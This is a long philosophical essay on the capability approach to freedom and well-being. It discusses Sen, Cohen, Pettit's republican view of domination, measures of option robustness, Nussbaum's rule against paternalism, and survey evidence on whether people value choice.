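A villager who no longer has to fear malaria is in much the same position as the baby. Other people improved her situation without her doing anything. Cohen would count this as an improvement in her life, but he denied that it was an exercise of freedom. Calling her "free from malaria" doesn't show that she exercised freedom, since a room can be free from dust without having any freedom.

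Cohen also complained that Sen's language implied an "athletic" view of people, on which their lives go well only insofar as they actively bring about the good things in them. In a phrase that Pettit quotes, he wrote that this "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". Pettit compares such a life to a holiday of early rising, hard walks and brisk swims, with no lounging in the sun. Begon describes the objection as the claim that capability theorists ignore the value of functionings that people achieve without exercising any freedom.

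Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended", and that his use of words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. Effective freedom doesn't require a person to do anything, so Sen can agree that being healthy is good for a person even when others have done all the work.

This is a good answer to the charge of athleticism, but it relies on the broad use of "freedom" that Cohen also objected to. Olsaretti presents Cohen's criticism as a dilemma: Sen must either define freedom too expansively or adopt too active a view of well-being. Sen's reply avoids the second problem but risks the first. Cohen returned to Sen's use of the word in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of *Inequality Reexamined*. According to Pettit, he accused Sen of finding freedom where people just happen to get what they prefer. Pettit doesn't defend Sen against this accusation.

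### When getting what one would choose is freedom

Pettit does think that a person can be free without being in control, but only under stricter conditions. Her preference has to be the reason she gets the result. For example, the people acting for her might follow her instructions, or guess what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss them if they guess wrong. She might also leave an arrangement alone while it suits her and step in if it no longer does. Pettit calls this "virtual" control. His later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, treats the difference between virtual and active control as independent of whether someone's freedom is direct or indirect.

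Pettit also requires that her preference would have been effective whatever she had preferred. Otherwise, a prisoner could set himself free by learning to like prison, an absurd result that Pettit takes from Isaiah Berlin and Sen. (He adds a further condition, that her success must not depend on the favour of more powerful people.)

Locke's man doesn't meet the requirement, because he could stay but not leave if he wanted to. Kim in scenario C and the consumer who has only one bundle left don't meet it either. The unconscious patient meets it if her doctors would have given her the treatment had she preferred it.

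Ending malaria doesn't clearly meet either of these conditions. A villager who preferred mosquitoes to insecticide could not stop a campaign that covered the whole valley. And the health ministry might have run the campaign to please a foreign donor, in which case the villagers got what they wanted by luck. In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen himself says that those in control must systematically act on what a person would choose, and must do so because the person would choose it. A government afraid of losing the next election might do this for the villagers as a group, but no single villager's preference would determine whether the campaign went ahead.

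Sen's two examples are therefore in tension. If getting what one would have chosen is enough for freedom, then ending malaria makes people freer, but the consumer who is left with the bundle she wanted has lost no freedom. If freedom also requires that one could have had something else, the consumer has lost some freedom, but ending malaria does not in itself make people freer.

Sen could say that these are different kinds of freedom, and that the consumer keeps her effective freedom while losing her options. This reply is consistent, but it means the malaria example can't help show that the consumer is worse off. People can agree that it is good to get what one would choose, even through other people's efforts, without thinking that unused alternatives are worth anything.

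He could also point out that ending malaria gives people new options of the ordinary kind. Someone who keeps getting fevers may be unable to hold a job, finish school or travel to see her family. Once she is healthy, she can combine these in different ways, so her capability set is larger even though she can't choose to live with malaria. This is probably the best reason for saying that public health makes people freer, because it doesn't depend on any special sense of "freedom". Cohen would still be right about a narrower point, that not having a fever would be good for her even if she did nothing with the new options.

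### Which of the three a refined functioning records

Sen writes x/S for choosing x from the set S. In this notation, the record for malaria covers only whether the villager has the disease, and the record for Kim leaves out the walk with a beating.

| Case | Were alternatives open? | Did the person decide? | Did they get what they would have chosen? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke's man | No | Yes | Yes | stay/{stay} |
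| Frankfurt's Jones | No | Yes | Yes | act/{act} |
| Kim in scenario C | Only at a severe cost | Disputed | Yes | home/{home} |
| Villager after the campaign | No | No | Yes | well/{well} |
| Starving woman | No | No | No | hungry/{hungry} |
| Scanlon, whose friends order | Yes | No | Yes | meal/menu |
| Tourist with the sweetbreads | Yes | Yes | No | sweetbreads/menu |

The records show which alternatives were open, as the notation was meant to do, but what counts as open depends on how one draws up the set. If the unconscious patient's doctors would have given her the treatment had she wanted it, someone could reasonably say it was open to her, although she could not have asked for it.

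The notation is less reliable at showing who decided. Strictly speaking, the entry for Scanlon is a mistake, because his friends did the *choosing*. But Fleurbaey's pair of achievement and opportunities would be the same whether Scanlon or his friends ordered the meal. Even Sen's definition helps little when the set contains only one option. If Black had stepped in and controlled Jones's brain, the record would still be act/{act}, unless one described Jones's action differently. Kim's record would also be the same if snow had kept him at home.

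The notation doesn't record whether people got what they would have chosen. Suppose a second poor woman has no food, but she shares the fasting man's religion and would have fasted today even with a full larder. Her record is hungry/{hungry}, the same as that of the woman who longs to eat. The second woman is in the position of Locke's man, and the first is like someone banging on the door of the same room. Most people would think their situations are very different, and the difference has nothing to do with their alternatives.

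The malaria campaign changes a villager's record from ill/{ill} to well/{well}. The change shows that her health has improved, but not that she would have chosen the improvement. So if Sen is right that ending malaria increases her effective freedom, that increase doesn't appear in her refined functioning.

An evaluator could add what the starving woman would have chosen, but would first have to decide which options to include. She would choose a meal over going without, and she might choose a palace over both. If the imagined set is large enough, hardly anyone gets what they would have chosen. If it includes only what the person can actually achieve, it is too small, because the starving woman would then count as getting what she would have chosen, the best thing available to her. The set needs to include the meal but not the palace, and the notation does not specify where to draw that line.

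Whether these additions are needed depends on why one values choice. Someone who agrees with Hurka can mostly work with S, but someone who agrees with Scanlon also needs to know who decided. A desire-satisfaction theorist mainly needs to know whether the person got what she wanted.

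## Good outcomes that depend on someone else's goodwill

Two people can achieve the same thing from the same set of options, and so both have the record x/S, even though one has a right to those options and the other has them only because someone powerful is kind. Pettit thinks the second person lacks the capability Sen cares about. To support this, he extends the argument that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to like prison.

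### Pettit's oil potentate

Suppose an employer keeps thwarting a servant because she is too proud to flatter him. If having his favour were enough for freedom, Pettit argues, she could free herself by learning to put up with flattering him, or by getting better at hiding what she does. He finds this as hard to accept as the case of the contented prisoner. But the prisoner still can't leave, whereas the servant who wins her employer's favour can do things she couldn't do before. Pettit therefore needs a reason to say that her gain isn't freedom. He argues that it is too fragile, because her employer may change his mind or she may become careless about pleasing him.

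Pettit's main example is an oil-rich potentate who spends his income on his poor subjects, perhaps on a whim. He provides food, foreign teachers and subsidised helicopters, and flies the seriously ill abroad for treatment. Nobody has to use any of this, and he will probably go on paying for it. In Pettit's terms, the subjects have good prospects of functioning but not the capability to function, because their choices depend on his goodwill. In a second version, they can improve their prospects further by fawning on him and his family. Pettit expects most readers to find that repellent, though he grants that it may be better than starving.

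If this is right, Sen's emphasis on capability commits him to what Pettit calls the republican view of freedom, that freedom is the absence of domination. Someone dominates another person if he has the power to interfere with her at will, even if he never uses it. The idea goes back to Rome, where a free person was someone without a master. Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham held instead that only actual interference takes away freedom. According to Pettit, their view made it easier for reformers to extend their concern to women and servants, since those with kindly masters would count as free and nobody would have to overhaul family or employment law. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains domination by starting with particular choices, but he still gives priority to the undominated person over the undominated choice.

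Pettit also considers whether people could do without choice if they were assured of good functionings. He thinks not, because an agency that can stop people from opting out can presumably also stop them from opting in, so they would have to stay in its favor. This doesn't always follow. A school attendance officer may be able to make a child go to school without having the power to turn the child away. Pettit could reply that the law restrains the officer and that parents can vote to change the law. But then the family's share of control over the arrangement is its protection, and the child still can't opt out.

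### Sen's three cases

Sen replied that the republican idea is important but can't replace his own. He describes a disabled woman who can't leave her house without help. In the first case, nobody helps her. In the second, she always has help, either from a social security system or from volunteers, and she goes out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her, and she also goes out whenever she likes.

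| | Can she go out? | Free to go out, on Sen's view of capability? | Free to go out, on the republican view, as Sen reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | No | No | No |
| **Help from goodwill** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Servants who must obey** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Looking only at the woman's capability to go out distinguishes the first case from the other two, but not the second from the third. A test for domination alone separates the third case from the others, but puts a woman who goes out every day in the same category as one who never does. Sen thinks ignoring that difference would leave a huge gap in a theory of justice, since it would imply that helping disabled people can't make them freer.

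That criticism is fair when the help comes from volunteers, but not when it comes from social security. Qizilbash notes in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* that Sen mentioned only volunteers in the first version of the example, from 2001. A woman with an enforceable right to a carer doesn't rely on anyone's kindness, so her position is closer to the third case. Pettit himself wants the state to guarantee social and medical security, because he thinks a disabled person who desperately needs a particular helper will put up with petty interference to placate the helper.

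Sen wants to keep both ideas because he thinks freedom has several aspects, and that the two conflict only if we insist on a single idea of freedom. In his example, parents who can't set up a school by themselves have to rely on public policy, but a new school still makes their children freer to get an education. The Mughal emperor Akbar ruled that nobody should suffer interference because of religion. Sen says this gave effective freedom to the many subjects who had faced discrimination because they weren't Muslims, though they couldn't have stopped Akbar from deciding otherwise. But he also accepts that enslaved people remain slaves even if they never want anything their master forbids.

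People who have experienced dependence give some support to both sides. Wolff and de-Shalit's *Disadvantage* (2007) combines philosophy with interviews in Britain and Israel, many with disadvantaged people or those who work with them. Many interviewees described complete dependence on others as a great disadvantage. But when the interviewers suggested "complete independence" as an ingredient of a good life, meaning that one can do exactly as one wishes without anyone's help, only a small minority were enthusiastic. Others rejected it or pointed out that everyone depends on other people to some extent.

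Qizilbash shows that Sen could distinguish the second case from the third without Pettit's idea. If relying on volunteers damages the woman's self-respect, she lacks a valuable functioning in the second case that she has in the third. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities already includes the social bases of self-respect. On this account, dependence would make someone worse off only if it damaged her self-respect, so a woman who accepted help cheerfully and thought no less of herself would have lost nothing.

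### Is domination only a risk?

Ian Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer deny that a master's unused power in itself takes away freedom. Moen associates them and Hillel Steiner with the liberal view that a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her. On this view, a master's power matters because he might use it. As Goldwater describes the dispute, Carter and Kramer treat unfreedom under a master as a matter of probability, so it could vary from one master to another.

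Carter's measure increases with a person's expected number of options, which is the sum of the probabilities that nobody will block each one. Suppose a servant has ten options and her employer has a 1 per cent chance of blocking each of them. Her expected number is 9.9, compared with 10 for someone who has the same options and no employer, so domination reduces it by a tenth of an option. It is sensible that the reduction would be much larger with a crueller employer.

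This approach can also explain much of what is repellent about the potentate. A subject who has to fawn to keep her benefits can't both keep them and speak her mind, and a careful account of what she can do would include the loss of that combination.

Republicans answer that slavery and unfreedom are conceptually connected. On Pettit's view, a person either has the status of a free person, which protects her from others' control, or lacks it. A slave lacks it however gentle the master is, so a low probability of interference can't make the slave free. Carter and Kramer can agree, as most people would, that a gentle master's slave is still a slave. They can also condemn slavery as a grave wrong, while denying that a person's being a slave shows how many options she has.

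Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, shows a separate fault in Carter's formula with the example of a mind-reading enemy who blocks whatever a person intends to do and leaves everything else alone. Suppose she has ten options and is equally likely to try any of them. Each is then open with a probability of 0.9, so her expected number of options is 9, although she would fail at whatever she tried. Cote instead measures how likely she would be to succeed at each option if she tried it, which gives a score of zero. But this measure still gives a high score to the slave of a kind master, because the master would let the slave do almost anything. Correcting the probabilities therefore doesn't capture Pettit's objection, which is that the slave depends on the master's goodwill.

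### Secure functionings

Wolff and de-Shalit examine dependence in terms of risk, using two of Sen's examples. In the Sundarbans, a forest on the coast of Bangladesh and West Bengal, very poor people gather wild honey to sell, and tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. In Dhaka, when Sen was a child, a Muslim labourer went to look for work in a Hindu area during a time of violence because his family had nothing to eat, and attackers stabbed him to death. These people differ from millions of others who are equally poor because of the danger they had to accept. That danger would not appear in a record of what they achieve on an ordinary day or in a list of what they could achieve.

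Wolff and de-Shalit therefore replace capability with "genuine opportunity for secure functioning". A functioning is secure if a person can count on keeping it without undue risk to her other functionings. People are disadvantaged when their functionings become insecure against their will, or when they can secure one only by endangering their other functionings in a way most people don't have to. The honey gatherers are disadvantaged by the danger they face because they have no reasonable alternative, unlike someone who climbs mountains for pleasure.

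They describe several ways in which risk does harm even if the feared event never happens. A tenant who might face eviction lies awake worrying about it. Someone afraid of attack pays for taxis or stays at home. A father who fears that illness will cut the family's income takes a second job and sees less of his children. People with insecure work put off marrying, and some eventually stop planning even when they could. Poor households also give up some basic needs to protect others. According to a report on Israel's economic crisis of 2002–3, 24 per cent of families went without other basic needs, such as medical supplies or continuous electricity, so that they could buy food.

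Wolff and de-Shalit suggest showing the level of a functioning and its security in a bar chart, where the height of each bar shows how well a person is doing and the width shows how secure that level is. They reject multiplying the level by the probability of keeping it, because a high but precarious income and a lower but safe one could then get the same score, which would hide the difference between them.

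Most of these harms occur because people know about the risk, or at least believe in it. Wolff and de-Shalit go further. They say that Bedouin families in the Negev desert, whose children had to cross a busy road to avoid a polluted gorge, were disadvantaged whether or not they knew the risks. That is plainly true of the families' prospects. It is less clear that a child who never learned of the danger, and came to no harm, had a worse life because of it. She would be in much the same position as Locke's man in the locked room.

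Security and non-domination often go together, but a person can have either without the other. Tigers make the honey gatherers' lives insecure without dominating anyone. A ruler who is certain to remain generous still dominates his subjects, even though their functionings are secure.

### Measuring how robust an option is

Cote measures both the probability that an option will disappear and how much would have to be different for that to happen. A kind master may be very unlikely to forbid something, even though he would only have to change his mind to do it. A great many things would have to go differently for a citizen of a stable democracy to lose the right to protest.

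To make this precise, Cote adapts the American philosopher David Lewis's work on statements about what would have happened, which compares possible situations by how similar they are to the actual one. Let D be the greatest distance from the actual situation that matters, and d(x) the distance to the nearest situation in which option x is unavailable. The grade of x is then:

- 0 if x is unavailable now;
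- d(x)/D if x is available now but would disappear within distance D;
- 1 if x would remain available throughout.

In the simplest version, a person's freedom is the sum of these grades. Suppose Sen's disabled woman wants to be able to visit the library, the park and her sister. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that D is 10, a volunteer's change of mind is at distance 2, a failure of the whole market for paid helpers is at distance 9, and both kinds of helper are 99 per cent reliable.

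| Measure | No help | Volunteers | Servants who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outings | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected number of outings | 0 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Sum of robustness grades | 0 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Only the robustness grades separate all three cases, and they put them in the order most people probably would. In this respect Cote improves on both Sen and Pettit.

The sum still isn't quite what a republican wants. If the volunteers offered 14 outings, the woman would score 2.8, which is more than she scores with three outings and servants. By this measure, a master could likewise make up for dominating someone by giving her more options. Pettit thinks that in normal circumstances people should not readily trade their independence for better prospects.

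Another drawback of the measure is that two people with only one option each can have different scores, although neither has any choice. Many comparisons also have no definite answer, because it is often unclear which of two imaginary situations is closer to the actual one. Carter and Ronen Shnayderman object that there is always a nearby situation in which a person is killed and loses every option at once, which would make all options equally fragile. Cote answers that republicans can count only situations in which someone takes the option away arbitrarily. The measure also leaves out how likely people are to succeed at what they try, and Cote concludes that Sen was right to want more than one measure.

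Another approach measures a person's freedom by what she can secure whatever anyone else does. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006) formalises this by finding the worst result others could impose on each of her possible actions, then taking the best of these. Suppose a subject can live on the potentate's provision, which is worth 10 to her if he continues it and 0 if he stops, or farm her own plot, which is worth 4 in either case. Her score is 4, and the potentate's kindness adds nothing to it, because Bervoets deliberately leaves out other people's preferences. This measure is close to Pettit's view and has the weakness Sen found in it, since the disabled woman whose volunteers might all stay at home scores no higher than if she had no volunteers.

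### A provider who never fails and cannot be overruled

Suppose a woman has a provider who gives her everything she needs and lets her choose among many ways of living. There is no risk that he will stop. Flattery has no effect on him, so she never has to please him. But neither she nor anyone else can dismiss or overrule him.

She lacks nothing when judged by her capability set. Carter and Kramer would find no loss of freedom, since the probability of interference is zero. Wolff and de-Shalit would also seem to count her functionings as secure, although they describe the width of a bar as the person's own "power to sustain" a functioning, and the power here is arguably all the provider's. Pettit would consider her dominated, because nothing outside the provider's own will obliges him to continue. The result on Cote's measure depends on what it would take for him to stop. Her options are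 fragile if he could stop tomorrow simply by deciding to, however certain it is that he won't, but they may be robust if he would first have to become a completely different person.

Pettit thinks few people would deny that depending on a potentate seriously reduces how much his gifts improve his subjects' lives. But Pettit's example is persuasive largely because the arrangement is fragile and encourages fawning, and by stipulation the woman's arrangement has neither problem. She can still only ask her provider for things, not insist on them. That may well give her a complaint about their relationship, but it makes her life go worse only if being able to insist is itself part of a good life, or if being unable to insist damages something else, such as her self-respect.

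In practice, nobody could be certain that a provider would never fail, so the power to dismiss him would be a valuable safeguard. Someone who was certain, and still wanted that power, would be like Sen's consumer asking for the return of bundles she was never going to buy.

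## When securing the outcome may matter more than offering the choice

Governments, parents and doctors often have to decide whether to offer people a choice or simply ensure a good result. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, argues that governments should normally offer the choice.

### Nussbaum's rule

Her rule is that governments should secure capabilities up to a threshold and let each citizen decide which of them to turn into functionings. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, and play. She sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability to be healthy, because promoting health may override people who have chosen to live less healthily.

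One of her reasons is respect for people's power to decide what their lives will be about. Another is pluralism, since a believer and an atheist can both accept a policy that makes people free to worship, but a policy of making people worship would suit only the believer.

Under the rule, governments must do more than leave people alone. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, points out that women in many countries have a nominal right to take part in politics but may face violence if they leave the house. To secure the capability, a government has to protect them from that violence.

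Nussbaum thinks functionings matter, since capabilities would be pointless if people slept through their whole lives. But she rejects the indirect utility rule, and writes that "options are freedoms, and freedom has intrinsic value". This resembles Sen's claim about the consumer with the shrunken budget set, but her purpose is to establish what a just state owes its citizens, and she deliberately offers no complete account of how well a life goes. Someone could therefore accept her rule because citizens have a claim to decide for themselves, while believing that some of them would live better if they didn't.

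### Her exceptions

Children are the clearest exception. Nussbaum defends compulsory education because adults' capabilities depend on it.

For people with severe cognitive disabilities, she keeps the same capabilities as the goal but allows a surrogate to exercise some of them, for example by voting on the person's behalf. Robeyns (2017) describes such cases differently in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*. She thinks all capability theorists agree that functionings should be the aim for infants, and for adults who have lost the ability to choose through advanced dementia or brain damage. The difference between the two descriptions often doesn't matter in practice. A guardian who decides what a man with dementia eats is securing his nourishment under either description. A surrogate vote gives him no more choice than he had before, though it may protect his interests and his equal standing.

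Dignity is the one exception Nussbaum makes for competent adults. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can pay back in return for respectful treatment, and humiliates anyone who keeps it. She thinks this is unacceptable even though it gives people an extra option, and that governments must treat everyone with respect. This exception takes little freedom from citizens because it restricts the government. A ban on slavery does restrict citizens, but Nussbaum says virtually all capability theorists would support one, even for people who wanted to sell themselves into slavery.

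Her view of safety is less definite. She finds reasonable safety rules plausible, and leaves organ sales, hard drugs and dangerous sports largely to political debate. But she and Sen reject the American philosopher Richard Arneson's proposal that governments should use their power to make people live healthily. It isn't obvious why a government may make people wear seat belts but not make them eat well. The difference may be how much of life the rule affects, since fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds and a compulsory diet would restrict people every day.

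In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) examined Nussbaum's statements about exceptions and derived five categories of cases in which a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting functionings. If he is right, such exceptions are a regular part of capability theories.

### Planning a life that others arrange

Two items on the list, practical reason and affiliation, have a special place because Nussbaum thinks they should shape how people enjoy the rest. She defines practical reason as being able to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on the planning of one's life. Planning a life means choosing and ordering the functionings that the other capabilities make possible. Practical reason also affects whether a government has provided the other capabilities properly. Nussbaum argues that people who are well nourished but can't plan their own diet and health are being looked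 after like infants, which falls short of what human dignity requires.

A government can't make up for the lack of one capability by giving people more of another, because Nussbaum treats the ten capabilities as different in kind. A citizen who is comfortable, well fed and safe still has a complaint if the state denies her religious freedom.

Someone whose life others arrange may still have part of the capability for practical reason. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's own trained abilities, from combined capabilities, which also include the circumstances needed to use them. If a woman's family decides where she lives, whom she marries and how she spends her days, but she can still think as clearly as anyone about what makes a life good, she has the internal capability but not the combined one. In time she may lose the internal one too, because, as Nussbaum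 notes, such abilities can disappear when people have no opportunity to use them.

It also matters whose plan the others are carrying out. A rich woman whose staff cook, drive and pay the bills does little for herself, but she has practical reason in full if they follow her plan. A nun who has vowed obedience lets her superiors plan her days, but she also keeps that capability as long as she could leave, because Nussbaum's rule doesn't require anyone to exercise it.

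A harder case is a woman whose guardians correctly work out how she would have planned her life, and carry out that plan before she has thought about it. If practical reason belongs on an objective list of what is good for people, she lacks one of those goods, because she didn't make the plan herself. But the comparison with infants doesn't show that practical reason belongs on the list. Nobody pities a baby for not planning its meals, and treating an adult like a baby may be offensive because it insults her, whether or not it makes her life worse.

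### When functionings should be the aim

In *Capabilitarianism*, Robeyns (2016) denies that a capability theory has to put choice before achievement. In her 2017 book, she adds that which should come first depends on the theory's purpose and on what else one believes about people and justice. Several considerations can help decide particular cases.

One reason to secure an outcome rather than offer a choice is that some people aren't competent to choose. Robeyns suggests that a steward could decide for them or someone could guide them through the decision. She extends the point to ordinary adults, citing research in psychology and behavioural economics which suggests that people often choose from impulse or habit and unintentionally harm their own interests. She thinks this could justify some modest paternalism, though she finds it just as consistent to let people make their own mistakes.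 The same research is also a reason to doubt officials' decisions, and officials usually know less about a person than she knows about herself.

It also matters whether a person can undo a bad choice. Someone who wastes his savings may be able to earn more, but someone who sells a kidney won't get it back. Irreversibility can't be decisive by itself, because having a child is just as permanent and few people want the state to decide who becomes a parent.

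People need some functionings in order to make later choices. Robeyns mentions the argument that people must have achieved some level of education and mental health before they can choose from their capability sets. If so, even someone who cares only about choice has a reason to secure those functionings. The same reasoning supports a ban on selling oneself into slavery.

Other people's choices can limit a person's capabilities, too. In one of Robeyns's examples, either of two spouses could take a demanding job, but not both, because they have small children. An evaluator who credits each of them with the capability will overstate what the couple can do, so she also needs to know which of them took the job.

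Finally, functionings are easier to observe than capabilities, which is a reason to measure them but not to impose them. Robeyns quotes Rod Hick and Tania Burchardt, who point out that researchers can safely infer capabilities from functionings in some cases but not in others. People don't choose to be assaulted, so a high rate of assault shows that people lack the capability to be safe. Where people's preferences differ, researchers may need more evidence. When comparing groups, Robeyns would treat unequal functionings as a sign of unequal capabilities unless there is a plausible reason why one group would choose differently.

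All these considerations except observability bear on whether to require a functioning. In four familiar cases they come out roughly like this:

| | Can the person choose competently? | Is a bad choice hard to undo? | Does it limit later choices? | Does it affect others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schooling for a child** | Not yet | Largely | Greatly | Somewhat |
| **Seat belt for an adult** | Mostly, but people neglect small risks | Yes, in a crash | Yes, in a crash | Somewhat |
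| **Measles vaccine for a child** | A parent decides | Yes, if the child becomes seriously ill | Yes, if the child becomes seriously ill | Greatly |
| **Religious fast for a healthy adult** | Yes | Seldom | Seldom | Hardly |

The case for compulsory schooling is strong, which is probably why few people object to it. But the argument stops applying when the child grows up, and it supports teaching her to read but not controlling what she reads.

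The case for seat belt laws depends more on how little they take away. Most drivers express nothing about themselves by leaving a belt undone. Banning motorcycles would also save lives, but it would take away more, because some people have built much of their lives around riding them.

Offering everyone the choice to vaccinate may not give everyone the capability to be protected from disease. Robeyns notes that her child's protection from polio or measles depends on whether enough other parents vaccinate their children. This dependence is a non-paternalistic reason to require vaccination, and it would hold even if every parent judged their own child's interests perfectly. But it doesn't show that a government has to compel parents, because enough of them may vaccinate their children voluntarily.

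Nothing in the table supports interfering with a healthy adult's fast. Officials also couldn't force someone to fast, because a person who isn't able to eat isn't fasting. Similarly, friendship or worship that a person can't refuse is at best an imitation. For functionings like these, Nussbaum's rule holds even for someone who cares only about results. Interference may be justified if the fast threatens the adult's life, or if a seven-year-old wants to fast for a month.

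### The charges of paternalism and perfectionism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and Nussbaum's rule seems designed to avoid it. Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, argues that capability theorists switch between different accounts of how functionings and capabilities are related. They emphasise capabilities when they want to avoid paternalism, and functionings when they want to avoid the fetishism that Sen found in Rawls.

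It is hard to value capabilities for what they do for people and still respect people's choices. If being able to be healthy matters only because health does, a government has little reason to respect someone's decision to ruin his health. But if that ability matters regardless of how he uses it, capabilities can start to look like Rawls's primary goods, valued apart from what they do for people.

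A government that never forces anyone to do anything still has to choose which capabilities to provide. Nussbaum thinks it should protect access to education but not the ability to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. That is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about which functionings are worth having, and a citizen who would rather have money is given access to education instead. Carter argues that capability theorists can remove all traces of paternalism only if they also recognise freedom's non-specific value, which doesn't depend on what people are free to do. Nussbaum would rather accept some paternalism than recognise this value, because she thinks some freedoms are trivial, some are bad and some limit other freedoms. The paternalism that remains in her theory is relatively mild, since adults can turn down most of what it offers.

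In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon responds to the charge by redefining capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in certain areas of life, rather than to perform particular valuable functionings. Nussbaum's list, for instance, includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction. A woman with no sexual desire may have no use for these, but she still has good reason to want control over what happens to her body. Begon's definition assumes less about what a good life contains, although it still assumes that control is important.

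The charge of perfectionism is about values rather than interference. Perfectionists believe that some activities and states are good for people whether or not they want them. According to *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’* (Jansson, 2016), Sen and Nussbaum have usually replied that they promote capabilities, so people remain free to choose. This answers the charge of paternalism better than the charge of perfectionism, because a list that includes education isn't neutral about its value, even if people are free to turn it down. Nussbaum adds that people from different cultures could agree on her list and that it is open to revision.

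Jansson argues that Sen's reliance on public discussion makes him a perfectionist too. Sen treats critical discussion as valuable before any discussion has approved it, so he must value the capabilities people need to take part. His procedure also rules out relying on tradition, authority or religion to decide what to value. Jansson seems right, which is awkward for those who hoped to defend choice without saying what is good for people, though not for anyone who already thinks autonomy is good for people.

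### An adult who chooses badly

Suppose Daniel has diabetes, lives on takeaways and forgets his medicine. His sister Ruth, a nurse, would reliably make better decisions for him. If she took over his meals and his money, he would be healthier and, by his own standards, happier.

Daniel's mistakes don't make him incompetent. He can be competent to make his own decisions even though Ruth would make better ones. If knowing better were enough to justify deciding for someone, nearly everyone would lose the right to make most of their own decisions, because somebody usually knows more about money, medicine or which jobs would suit them. Ruth can also help in other ways, such as cooking with him or reminding him about his tablets.

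She has a stronger case where a mistake would be permanent. Untreated diabetes can blind people, and losing his sight would limit much of what Daniel could do later. That might justify insisting that he take his medicine, but it doesn't justify choosing his films.

Some people would reply that Daniel has had his opportunities and must live with the results. Robeyns points out that in practice it is often impossible to know why someone made a bad decision, and so whether to hold them responsible for it. Going blind would be just as bad for Daniel whether or not he was responsible.

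If choosing has intrinsic value, Daniel loses something when Ruth takes over. He may still be better off overall, unless a little more choice is always worth more than any amount of health, which is hard to believe. Nussbaum denies that one capability can make up for another, but her claim is about what a government owes him, so it doesn't settle whether he is better off. Ruth could therefore improve his life and still wrong him by taking his decisions away. If he asks her to take over and can change his mind, she probably doesn't wrong him, and he is using his practical reason much as the nun did.

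If Daniel hasn't agreed, Ruth could have a good reason for each step and still bring about a bad result. She might take charge of his diet, then his money, then the friends he drinks with, and be right each time about what would happen if she didn't. Daniel could end up healthy and solvent but with nothing left to plan. To avoid that, Ruth would have to limit how much of his life she runs, even where she would run it better than he would.

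## Evidence on whether people value choosing and benefit from it

Experiments can't settle whether Daniel would lose something by letting Ruth run his life, because that is partly a question about value. But researchers can find out whether people want to choose even when choosing brings them nothing else, and whether people who choose end up happier or healthier. Neither finding would fully establish Sen's claim, because people want many things that do them no good, and if choosing makes someone happier, she may have reason to value it only for that happiness.

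How much the evidence matters depends on one's theory of well-being. On a desire-satisfaction theory, evidence that people want to decide for themselves directly supports the claim that choosing is good for them. An objective-list theorist can treat the same evidence only as a sign of what people believe. For a hedonist, only results about how people feel count.

Economists also use "intrinsic value" more loosely than philosophers do. In an experiment, it usually means how much more someone will give up to make a choice herself than she expects to earn by making it. That difference includes the value of enjoying the choice and of avoiding the irritation of being overruled, which philosophers would count as instrumental.

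### Comparing hospital plans in ten countries

Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, put a version of Sen's consumer example to 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Japan and Turkey. They described two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each need a minor operation and four days in hospital to recover. Each man's insurance plan offers between one and three hospitals. All the hospitals are equally good at surgery, but their percentage ratings for staff and comfort differ.

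Participants compared 15 pairs of plans. For each pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. Under the indirect utility rule, which plan is better should depend only on which hospital is best. Ferreira and colleagues therefore counted an answer as showing intrinsic value if someone broke this rule by preferring the plan they thought gave more freedom, while judging its best hospital to be no better than the other plan's.

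Judging by their own answers, participants faced this conflict between freedom and quality in about seven of the 15 comparisons on average, and they favoured the freer plan in 48 per cent of these. Nearly everyone faced at least one conflict. Of those who did, 85 per cent favoured the freer plan at least once, and 58 per cent at least three times.

The 85 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who slipped in that direction one time in ten would have about an even chance of doing so at least once in seven opportunities. The 48 per cent is much harder to explain as slips. Participants were also fairly consistent, in that most of those who favoured the freer plan when the extra hospital was bad also did so when it was better.

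The answers varied a lot with the hospitals on offer. These are the percentages of all participants who gave each answer in five of the comparisons (the rest thought the plans equal or gave the opposite answer about freedom):

| Smaller plan | Larger plan | Larger plan gives more freedom | Larger plan is better | Smaller plan is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | Adds one with worse staff but more comfort | 78.6 | 60.0 | 7.8 |
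| Two good hospitals | Adds one slightly worse than both | 66.9 | 40.7 | 14.5 |
| Two good hospitals | Adds a very bad one | 55.2 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Two hospitals, one of them outstanding | Adds another good one | 67.6 | 25.2 | 10.5 |
| One very good hospital | Has three much worse ones instead | 68.5 | 15.9 | 72.5 |

Most people thought a serious alternative to a single hospital was worth having. Far fewer saw any benefit in having a very bad hospital as the alternative, and slightly more thought it made the plan worse. These results fit better with the view that unchosen alternatives matter when they are worth considering than with the view that every extra option counts.

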